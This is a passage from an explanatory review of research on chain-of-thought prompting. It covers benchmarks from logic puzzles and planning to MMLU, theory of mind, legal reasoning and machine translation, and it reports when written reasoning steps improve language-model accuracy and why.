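A model can answer a true-or-false question correctly through bad reasoning. To catch this, Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA, a test in which a program can check every sentence of the model's rationale.

In one question, the rules include that each cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, carnivores are mammals and mammals are vertebrates. Given that Fae is a cat, the task is to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. The proof has two steps. Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. Both steps apply *modus ponens*, the rule of deduction that if all A are B, and x is an A, then x is a B.

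A program generates the categories, the proof and the simple sentences that express them. It can therefore also run in reverse, turning the model's sentences back into logical formulas and comparing them with the correct proof. Saparov and He classified each step in three ways:

- *Validity*: whether the step follows from what came before. Concluding that every carnivore is a cat would be invalid.
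- *Atomicity*: whether the step uses one deduction or skips some. Going from "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is a mammal" skips a deduction.
- *Utility*: whether the step belongs to the proof. "Fae is a mammal" follows from "Fae is a carnivore", but it leads away from the question about herbivores. Saparov and He call such a step *misleading*.

GPT-3 models were tested in 48 experiments of 400 questions each, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Only the largest, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. Most of its individual steps were valid. In five-step proofs about invented categories such as "wumpus", 93.2% of its steps met the strictest standard of validity and 5.9% were invalid.

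When a proof failed, the model had usually first left the correct path by choosing a valid step that did not lead to the conclusion. The longer it stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He also tried worked examples that showed a search running into dead ends and recovering from them, but the pattern of errors stayed the same.

Accuracy on five-step proofs also fell to chance when the question listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof uses. The task was easier with real categories, and the model then did no worse on five steps than on three, apparently because it could skip steps by using facts learned in training. Invented categories give a better test of deduction because questions about real ones, such as cats and mammals, also test knowledge of biology.

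All of these experiments used written steps, so they describe the quality of the steps and do not give a gain over direct answers.

### Logic in everyday English

PrOntoQA uses one rule of deduction and very plain sentences. FOLIO, one of the logic tests in the comparison with a theorem prover, is closer to ordinary prose. To build it, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write 1,430 conclusions to 487 sets of premises, with a logical formula for each sentence so that a program could verify the answers.

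In one set of premises, there are six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey, and the other premises rule out five of the types, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true. "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. Always giving the most common of the three answers would score 38.5%.

With eight worked examples, GPT-4 scored 64.2% with direct answers and 68.9% with written steps. The 4.7-point gain is about eleven of the 226 test questions, so much of it could be chance. Llama 3.1 70B gained a similar 2.9 points in tests by Sprague and colleagues. Two methods that pass GPT-4's logic to a solver scored 73.1% and 78.1%, and people trained in formal logic scored 96.0%.

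Han and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong verdicts and found that in about 65% of them, the model failed to build a correct chain for a problem with many steps. Another 25% contained a false deduction within a step. The rest involved sentences that were hard to parse or shortcuts from common sense. As in PrOntoQA, failures to build the chain were more common than faulty single deductions. GPT-4 scored 75.4% on stories that people had written from scratch, but only 53.1% on those built from longer logical templates.

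The gain on FOLIO is small and the gains on the letter and coin puzzles are large, although all three are symbolic tasks. In the puzzles the next step is always obvious, whereas on FOLIO the model must choose which premises to combine, and writing out its reasoning does not correct a poor choice.

### BIG-Bench Hard and faulty examples

BIG-Bench Hard covers a wider range. Suzgun and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They kept 23 tasks that had a human baseline and a simple way to score answers, and on which no reported model had beaten the average person. Some are algorithmic, such as evaluating Boolean expressions or sorting words, while others are closer to ordinary language, such as working out a date from a description. Excluding tasks that models already did well makes large gains more likely.

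In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) found that written steps raised the average score of Codex, a model from OpenAI trained on program code. The improvement came mainly from the algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks, the steps helped little or lowered the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues' main experiment tested whether the reasoning in the worked examples has to be correct. They rewrote the examples so that the logic was wrong but the final answer was still right. For the expression "not ((not not True))", the altered rationale dropped two of the three "not"s on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, and still arrived at False. Codex scored nearly as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than with direct answers. The researchers also found that the original prompts for at least three of the tasks already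 contained mistakes. In one, −41 turned into −61 halfway through a multiplication, but the result was still the correct 123.

They concluded that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the gain. This does not show that the model's own reasoning can be invalid too. An example with invalid reasoning still shows the model that it should break up the expression, work on one part at a time and give the answer last, and the model can do this correctly even if the example did not. The zero-shot results fit this reading, because a single sentence with no reasoning to copy also produces large gains.

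### Do the examples teach a procedure?

If the logic in the examples matters so little, a model may not be learning a method from them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* with planning puzzles, where they could write out a complete method and then make the problems longer.

One study used Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a planner moves blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. A program checks that every move is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal. In the simplest version, called table-to-stack, every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

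Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from general to specific. At the general end was "Let's think step by step". The "progression proof" fits any planning problem written in a standard formal language, and annotates each move with the state before it, the reason the move is allowed and the state after it. A third prompt gives a method for any Blocksworld problem, which is to put every block on the table and then rebuild. The fourth covers only table-to-stack problems. The scores on 261 such problems, in percent, were:

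| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Solved examples without reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Unstack everything, then rebuild | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Table-to-stack method | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues argue that prompts help only when they are very specific to the problem. The two most general prompts did add almost nothing. The unstack-and-rebuild method fits their argument less well, since it applies to every Blocksworld problem and still raised GPT-4's accuracy to 51.3%. For Claude 3 Opus, it worked better than the narrower method.

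In one test of chain-of-thought prompting on block-stacking problems, the examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the problems went up to 20. Accuracy collapsed after a handful of blocks with every prompt, although the methods in the prompts work for a stack of any height. Someone who had learned the method from the examples would not need new ones for a taller stack. A conventional planning program solves all of these problems.

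They then extended the older puzzles in the same way, using GPT-4-Turbo. On coin flip, accuracy with the worked examples from Wei and colleagues stayed at 90% or above until 31 steps. On last letters, the gain from written steps disappeared as names grew longer, and the model's answers contained the right letters but in the wrong order or number. Accuracy with written steps also fell when the task changed slightly, from 51.1% for joining last letters to 27.0% for joining last vowels.

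In a third test, models evaluated bracketed expressions such as 3/(9−(5+(1))), which equals 1. Every intermediate result was a single digit, which leaves only 118 possible one-step calculations. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all 118 right, but GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that errors do not simply accumulate, and that the model never learned the procedure. The first inference does not quite follow, because a model that can do every calculation may still lose its place or miscopy a bracket in a long expression, and those errors also accumulate.

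One reply to the wider objection is that Wei and colleagues claimed only that large models can handle problems somewhat longer than the examples, while the coin-flip results of Stechly and colleagues cover much longer ones. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) attributes the failures to the format rather than to the model's capacity to learn from a prompt. A chain of thought runs in one direction, while many planning problems require trying a path, abandoning it and going back. That may explain failures on hard planning problems, but table-to-stack problems need no backtracking. A better explanation for those, from the same paper, is that models lose track of where the blocks are as they carry out a plan.

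Planning also differs from the letter and coin puzzles because a plan is a list of moves. Even a direct answer therefore includes intermediate steps, so a rationale has less to add. The three models in the experiment predate built-in reasoning, so their scores do not show how well current models plan.

### One pass, one bounded amount of work

The experiments do not explain why writing anything down helps. One explanation comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer produces each token by passing the text once through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the output of the layer below. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but adds no layers, so the number of operations that can depend on one another stays limited.

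The model runs another forward pass for each token it writes. Suppose four people take turns choosing whether to flip a coin. If the model writes the coin's state after each person, each pass needs only the last state and the next person's action, whereas answering immediately requires a single pass to account for all four actions.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) formalise this as a theorem in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any procedure can reach with a fixed number of passes, however long the input. If a model's finished rationale is replaced with something that does not depend on what the model wrote, such as filler words, the answer comes from only the input, the filler and a final pass. This is a procedure with a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

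In the main test, an object can be in any of 60 orientations, and the model has to name the final one after a list of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, just as giving a book a quarter turn and then flipping it over leaves it in a different position from flipping it first. Small transformers trained to write the orientation after each rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of those steps, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

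The same experiment measured how many rotations a model could follow in one pass, without written steps. A model with two layers could follow about 8, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models trained to write only every second or every fourth orientation did no better than guessing on long lists.

Existing models showed the same pattern on the rotation puzzle when it was written in words. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with built-in reasoning, got 62% right on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. With its reasoning replaced by filler, it scored at most 3%. Replacing steps with dots also failed in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, because dots add text but carry no intermediate result from one pass to the next.

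The theorem does not show that every symbolic puzzle needs written steps. A model can solve coin flip in a single pass, because the order of the flips does not matter and it only has to check whether their number is odd. PaLM 540B solved the two-person version with direct answers. But models do not always learn such a shortcut in training. He and colleagues found that models without written steps scored only about 25% on another rotation-like puzzle that one pass can solve in principle. A gain from written steps on coin flip can therefore reflect what a particular model has learned rather than a limit on all transformers.

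No one knows how much ordinary mathematics a model can do in one pass, so He and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell without a rationale. Replacing the rationale with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The remaining accuracy ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model, which could do more in one pass. Shuffling the sentences of a finished rationale lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. This does not mean that the order of the reasoning is unimportant, because the model had already done the work and only had to find the sentence with the answer.

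### Splitting one choice into several

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain the gain differently. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers and derive an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Written steps replace this one choice with a series of smaller ones, with m₁ options at the first step, m₂ at the second, and so on. The bound is then proportional to

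m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …

With N = m₁ × m₂ × …, steps help when the sum of these terms is smaller than their product.

In the last-letter task, a two-word name has 26 × 26 = 676 possible answers. If d is 2, the exponent is 1, so the bound for a direct answer is proportional to 676. Picking the letters one at a time reduces this figure to 26 + 26 = 52. For four words, the figures are 456,976 and 104, so the advantage of working in steps grows quickly with the number of words.

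The formula also implies that a rationale can be too long. Each additional step is another chance to choose wrongly, and once the choices are small enough, dividing them further only adds errors. Under the formula, the best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N. When Nadgir and colleagues varied the instructions to Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500, the error was lowest at an intermediate length. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on problems from AIME, a harder competition, except in the most difficult group, which had no clear best length. They regard these results as support for the theory but not proof.

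Coin flip does not fit this formula. It has only two possible answers, so with d at 2 the bound for a direct answer is proportional to 2. A chain of four steps comes to about 4.8, even after allowing for the many chains that lead to the same answer. The steps should therefore hurt, yet they raised LaMDA's score by 50 points. The derivation assumes that similar inputs usually have the same answer, but in coin flip changing one "flips" to "does not flip" reverses it. The difficulty is keeping track of the coin, which the theory of passes describes better than a count of possible answers.

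## Commonsense, factual knowledge and multi-step reading

In the coin and rotation puzzles, each step is a small operation on the result of the previous step. Questions in ordinary language can also take several steps, but these usually involve remembering a fact or finding one in a text. Writing out the steps helps much less with these questions. The model may lack the facts, which writing cannot supply, or the steps may be too easy to need writing out.

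### Three kinds of question

CommonsenseQA tests recall of things that nearly everyone knows. In one question, which takes almost no reasoning, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. In the rationale they wrote for it, Wei and colleagues state that the answer must be a place with a lot of people, which leaves only populated areas.

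StrategyQA tests *decomposition* with yes-or-no questions that do not mention the facts needed to answer them, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The solver has to realise that density matters, recall that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, and compare it with water's. The pear is less dense, so it floats and the answer is no.

MuSiQue and HotpotQA test *combining evidence* by supplying the facts in separate passages. Sprague and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin. One passage might name Alexander Fleming as the discoverer, another might call him British, and a third might give London as the capital of Britain. Researchers call each move from one fact to the next a *hop*. HotpotQA adds distracting passages, and MuSiQue is designed to block shortcuts by making each part of a question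 depend on the part before.

### The first results

Wei and colleagues found large gains in arithmetic, but their commonsense results were mixed. PaLM's gain on CommonsenseQA was minimal. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA were the only two tests in the study on which GPT-3 did not gain.

PaLM 540B scored 75.6% on StrategyQA with written reasoning steps, against 69.4% for the best earlier system. This difference does not measure the gain from the steps, because the earlier system was a different model. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, such as one in which the soccer player Joao Moutinho catches a pass in an American football championship, PaLM scored 95.4% with steps, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. That difference does not measure the gain from the steps either, because it compares the model with a person.

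Wei and colleagues suggested that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and direct answers improve little as models grow. CommonsenseQA questions take hardly any steps, and on all the commonsense tests larger models gave better direct answers, which left less room for chain-of-thought prompting to improve them.

### Gains test by test

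Sprague and colleagues compared direct answers with written steps on many more tests. One was MuSR, a set of long stories in three parts: murder mysteries, questions about where a character would look for an object, and problems of assigning people to tasks. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to medical genetics, along with a harder version called MMLU Pro. The scores for two of their 14 models, in percent and without worked examples, were:

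| Test | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, steps | Gain | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87.3 | 86.5 | −0.8 | 74.9 | 68.5 | −6.4 |
| StrategyQA | 85.5 | 84.5 | −1.0 | 68.6 | 73.7 | +5.1 |
| MuSiQue | 70.1 | 73.5 | +3.4 | 64.7 | 62.6 | −2.1 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 70.8 | 87.6 | +16.8 | 57.2 | 70.4 | +13.2 |
| MuSR, object placements | 45.3 | 67.6 | +22.3 | 53.5 | 55.5 | +2.0 |
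| MuSR, team allocations | 63.6 | 64.0 | +0.4 | 48.0 | 44.0 | −4.0 |
| MMLU | 83.4 | 87.5 | +4.1 | 67.5 | 72.6 | +5.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 55.0 | 72.1 | +17.1 | 38.0 | 44.8 | +6.8 |

On average across all 14 models, chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.2 on MuSiQue, but raised them by 4.3 on StrategyQA. Weaker models gained the most on StrategyQA. The seven models that scored below 70% with direct answers gained between 5 and 10 points, while none of the other seven gained more than 5 and three lost a little.

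Some of that gain comes from replies being easier to score, not from better reasoning. When Gemma 2 9B answered StrategyQA questions directly, the scoring program could not find an answer in 11.7% of its replies, compared with 0.3% when it wrote out steps. Its score was 66.4% with direct answers and 73.7% with steps. If the program counted the unreadable replies as wrong, about 75% of the readable direct answers were correct, so the steps did not make the model more accurate. The same problem could explain most of GPT-4o mini's rise from 82.6% to 93.3% on a set of school science questions, because 10% of its direct answers there were unreadable.

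The large gains on MuSR's murder mysteries fit the earlier finding that steps help with execution, because the solver has to check motive, means and opportunity for each suspect and keep track of the results. On team allocations, ten of the 14 models did worse with steps, but worked examples changed this for some. With an example in the prompt, steps raised Llama 3.1 70B from 63.6% to 89.2% and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 54.4% to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues think the last step of these problems is hard to follow from the instructions and clearer from an example.

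### Which gains are more than chance

Differences of a few points can arise by chance, and a study with many comparisons will find some. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and reading, making 182 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about nine of these would look significant even if chain-of-thought prompting never helped. They applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, in this case to 0.00027. They tested each gain by repeatedly resampling the test questions and checking how much the gain varied.

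Of the 182 comparisons, 59 passed. These included 26 of the 28 on MMLU and MMLU Pro, 10 on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR. The other 17 were spread across the remaining tests.

A small gain can pass this test if the benchmark has enough questions. MMLU has about 14,000, so a three-point gain can easily pass, while MuSR has only about 750 and needs a much larger gain. The gains on MMLU are real, but most are small.

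### The equals sign in MMLU

MMLU covers many subjects, so its overall gain does not show which questions benefit. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and rationale to predict where writing out the steps would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The equals sign was the most useful clue, and checking for it alone worked as well as the full classifier.

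They then divided the questions into two groups. The first contained every question where the text or the model's written response included "=", and the second contained the rest. They calculated how much each group contributed to the total gain.

GPT-4o gained 4.2 points overall on MMLU in this analysis. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.3% of the test but contributed 2.4 of those points, while the other 89.7% contributed 1.8. The gain was therefore about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, where 44% of the questions had an equals sign, the gains were about 39 points and 1 point respectively.

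Sprague and colleagues report that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU, but the share varied widely between models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B, with a median of about 62% across the 14 models. The pattern was clearer on MMLU Pro, where the shares ran from 51% to 98% and the median was about 89%. The MMLU shares are also percentages of small gains, since Llama 3.1 70B improved by only 1.9 points overall.

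The subjects that benefited most were also mathematical. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics. Business was among the top subjects on MMLU Pro, but many of its questions involved calculations about money.

The equals sign is an imperfect marker of symbolic work. Questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section ask for a verdict on two separate situations in a single answer. Some papers report large gains from chain-of-thought on this section, and Sprague and colleagues point out that the model has to settle two questions and then combine the results, which is a small symbolic task without any equation. The sign also often appears only in the model's steps, which limits its use for deciding in advance when to ask for them.

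### Missing knowledge or easy steps?

Writing out reasoning cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. But a model may have learned a fact and still fail to give it in a direct answer, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) shows with questions that need a single fact, such as where the band Oasis played their first show. In the strongest models, between 10% and 20% of facts were accessible only with built-in reasoning. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Since such questions require no deduction, the paper concludes that the reasoning mainly helps the model reach knowledge it already has.

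*Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with their built-in reasoning on and off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. It also reports that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored.

Asking for steps in the prompt has a smaller effect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models with built-in reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 and 1.3 points on two tests of factual questions. The phrase did not help the same models on competition mathematics, where they seem to reason well enough without it.

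Reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tracked individual trivia questions as Qwen3 models switched from direct answers to built-in reasoning. The switch corrected some answers and introduced errors in others. When a model is unsure of a fact, a longer rationale adds no new evidence and gives the model more chances to confuse one name with another.

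Some of the apparent gain in accuracy also comes from models guessing more often, which produces more right answers and more wrong ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that built-in reasoning raised the accuracy of most models on factual questions, especially those that needed several hops. But Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more than 58% of questions with reasoning off, and it gave more false answers with reasoning on.

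Sprague and colleagues favour the view that the steps are too easy, arguing that StrategyQA questions may take several steps but that none is hard to carry out. This is convincing for CommonsenseQA, where GPT-4o got 87.3% right without writing out any steps, but less so for questions that combine two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models answered two simple questions correctly but failed when one question joined them. In some cases the model had found the linking fact internally, but its later layers did not use it.

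*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions with all the facts in the prompt, so missing knowledge could not explain failure. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more said that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the question asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model had to answer immediately, without first naming the person who linked the two facts. No model with 8 billion parameters reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, though some reached about 50% when no other text surrounded the facts.

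Given these results, it is surprising that written steps did not help on MuSiQue. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, answered 64.7% of its questions directly. Perhaps the passages contain enough clues for a model to find the answer without following every step, although the designers tried to prevent this. If so, the lack of a gain is due to the test as much as to the models.

Each explanation covers only some kinds of question. Easy reasoning steps explain the results on CommonsenseQA, while many errors on obscure facts occur because the model lacks the knowledge or cannot easily recall it. Writing out the reasoning should help most when a model knows the facts but cannot combine them in a single step.

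### Extra hops in reasoning models

A model that writes out its steps can take too many. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) gave six reasoning models questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and an easier test, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and labelled 1,080 of the responses by hand. They counted a hop each time a model drew evidence from a new document, and compared the total with the number of hops the question required.

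On the easier test, most models took exactly the right hops in about 80% of their responses, and nearly all their answers were correct. On MuSiQue, the larger models took exactly the right hops in only 45% to 65% of responses. The most common failure on all three tests was taking extra hops. Some models continued after reaching the answer, while others went through irrelevant documents on the way to it. Models took the most extra hops on HotpotQA, which includes distracting passages. Larger models made fewer mistakes on simple questions but still took unnecessary hops on harder ones.

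GPT-3 made a similar mistake on the PrOntoQA proofs, often choosing a valid step that did not lead to the conclusion. Yadav and colleagues did not test direct answers, so they measured the quality of the steps but not how much the steps helped.

### Other people's beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a classic test, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the test-taker must say where the first will look for it. Harder versions involve beliefs about other beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes.

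Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Switching on built-in reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised its score from 67.4% to 72.9% on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state. It lowered the score from 70.5% to 64.8% on ToMATO, which uses conversations, and from 55.8% to 48.1% on HiToM, which nests beliefs up to four deep. Among other developers' models, those with built-in reasoning also did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO than those without it. Results on HiToM were mixed, and Qwen3-32B gained about 9 points.

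More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on the same test were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions of this kind.

A token limit may explain part of the effect. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English) where they could, so some of the long wrong answers may come from models that ran out of tokens before they finished. That would also help explain why Qwen3-8B rose to 70.6% on HiToM when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

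Moderate steps did help models without built-in reasoning. On HiToM, a chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B, with its built-in reasoning off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. These gains are larger than those on CommonsenseQA or MuSiQue, probably because nested beliefs require the model to track who saw what.

A smaller study is more favourable to built-in reasoning. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, compared Claude with its reasoning on and off. Both versions got full marks on the classic test. On 14 questions with small changes designed to mislead, Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 with reasoning and 0.50 without.

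In one of these questions, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and then labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, rather than giving it a new ability. The test had only 14 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

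### Legal decisions

Legal decisions combine all three demands, since the solver has to recall the law, break the case into issues and gather evidence from a long document. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, built a test from 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions. They measured how many elements of an expert's reasoning each model covered, and used DeepSeek-R1 to grade the logic of each response.

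One prompt described the case and asked for a full chain of reasoning. Another added a sequence of steps written by legal experts, which began with how the inside information arose and ended with the penalty. Both prompts ask for written reasoning, so the experiment compares the model's own steps with an expert's and does not measure the gain over a direct answer. The scores for three of the models, in percent, were:

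| Model | Elements covered, own steps | Elements covered, expert's steps | Logic grade, own steps | Logic grade, expert's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |

The expert's steps helped GPT-4o and all four models trained on legal texts, but hurt most of the reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Legal experts who read the responses found that the imposed sequence led these models to misapply provisions and invent parts of the analysis. The researchers attribute this to the sequence interfering with a way of reasoning the models have already learned. This explanation is incomplete, because the expert's steps also lowered both scores for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which have no built-in reasoning. Results were better when Yu and colleagues asked models to plan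 their own sequence before starting the analysis than when they gave them the expert's.

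## Translation

Translation tests whether a model can express a meaning in words that a native speaker would find natural. No formula can determine whether a translation is good, because two good translations of the same sentence can share hardly any words.

Written reasoning steps probably also help less with translation than with a long calculation. A translation is already a long answer, so the model can build on the words it has written, much as a block-stacking plan includes its own intermediate steps.

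### How a program scores a translation

Two test sets recur in this research. FLORES-200 has about 1,000 test sentences in some 200 languages. WMT24++ has English paragraphs with human translations into 55 languages and dialects. It is named after WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that also runs a competition.

BLEU, the oldest metric still in common use, counts the short runs of words that an output shares with a human reference translation. If the reference reads "The pencil has lost its importance" and the model outputs "Pencils matter less than they used to", the BLEU score is close to zero.

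COMET is a *learned metric*, a neural network trained on a large number of human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation, given the source text and a reference. Researchers usually report its scores on a scale of about 0 to 100. xCOMET is a larger model of the same kind, and CometKiwi works without a reference. MetricX is also a learned metric, but its scores run from 0 to 25 and a higher score means more errors. More recently, researchers have asked a strong language model to score each translation.

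All of these scores estimate how people would judge a translation. A gain of one COMET point predicts slightly higher ratings from people, but most of the studies below did not check this with human raters.

### Step by step, word by word

In an early test on 20 sentences, the step-by-step prompt in *Towards Making the Most of ChatGPT for Machine Translation* lowered ChatGPT's COMET score from 72.4 to 69.3 for English to German and from 68.3 to 59.5 for English to Chinese.

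The prompt did not explain what a step was, and ChatGPT split the sentence into pieces. In one example, the sentence said that newer ways of writing had relegated the pencil to lesser uses. ChatGPT translated "the pencil" as "der Bleistift" and "has been relegated" as "wurde zurückgestuft", then joined the pieces in German with little change. Its direct answer rephrased the sentence so that newer methods push the pencil into a lesser position.

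The researchers also tried a prompt with one worked example. The scores were 69.6 for German and 61.1 for Chinese, still below the direct answers. The example was a numbered list of English words with their German equivalents, so it demonstrated the word-by-word translation that was lowering the scores.

A three-point drop on twenty sentences is weak evidence, although the drop of almost nine points for Chinese is harder to dismiss. Naming the correct domain in the prompt did help. On about 2,000 news sentences translated into Chinese, telling ChatGPT that the text was news raised the score from 58.8 to 59.6, while telling it that the text was biomedical lowered it to 57.9.

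### Analysing first and revising afterwards

Human translators also work in stages. They read the text and plan, write a draft, and then revise it, rather than translating word by word. Two prompting methods from 2024 imitate parts of this process.

Zhiwei He and colleagues designed Multi-Aspect Prompting and Selection (MAPS), in which the model analyses the source text before translating it. The model lists the text's keywords, its topics, and similar sentences with their translations. It then translates the text three times, using one of these lists each time, and once without any of them. MAPS selects the best of the four translations using a metric that requires no reference translation.

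When a system uses a metric to choose among candidate translations, its final score can be inflated, because a related metric used for evaluation may score the same translations highly. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may be biased towards such systems.

Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues combined analysis with revision in *Translating Step-by-Step*. Their method has four stages:

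1. *Research*. The model picks out idioms and other phrases that are hard to translate. For a sentence about a chick's down, it should note that "down" means feathers.
2. *Draft*. The model translates the text with these notes in view.
3. *Refine*. The model improves the draft.
4. *Proofread*. In a new conversation, the model checks the refined version against the source.

"Translating Step-by-Step" (Briakou et al., 2024) used Gemini to translate texts longer than a sentence through research, drafting, refining and proofreading. It reported better translations at successive stages and the best results to date on the WMT24 test. The research stage resembles the rationale for a word problem because it comes before any answer exists, while refining and proofreading start from a complete answer. A gain from the whole sequence therefore does not show whether the analysis or the revision produced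 it.

### "Translate again"

Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, separated the two with a simple control. The model translates the text directly, and the user then asks it three times to translate again and do better, with the earlier conversation in context. The control uses four calls to the model, like the four-stage method, but includes no analysis.

Researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on translation from English into eight languages, including Czech, Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese. The texts were 960 segments from WMT24++, which they also merged into 221 short documents. They scored the translations with COMET and CometKiwi.

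A draft written after the research stage was at best slightly better than a direct translation, mainly for Gemini on whole documents. Revision brought most of the improvement. With GPT-4o mini, a single request to translate again gave better results than research, drafting and refinement together. Later rounds added little and sometimes lowered Gemini's score.

The research notes might still have helped in ways that don't show up in an average, so Wu and colleagues ran an attribution test. For each source text, they compared a translation written after the research stage with one written directly. GPT-4o listed the main differences between the two and counted how many on each side could be traced to the notes. If the translation written after research had more of these, they called it faithful to the notes.

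The notes clearly changed the translations, but translations whose COMET scores fell were faithful about as often as those whose scores rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that the notes contain errors as well as useful information, and that the errors carry through to the translation. The test relies on one judge, GPT-4o, and on COMET to decide which translations improved.

The experiment shows that an earlier translation helped and that commentary about the source added little. It is not evidence for direct answers, because the control also has text before its final answer.

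### Built-in reasoning on and off

Reasoning models add a different kind of step, which nobody designed for translation. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, ran four of them with and without built-in reasoning on nine WMT24++ language pairs, all from English. The average xCOMET scores were:

| Model | Direct answer | Built-in reasoning | Gain |
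|---|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 | −1.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 | −0.3 |
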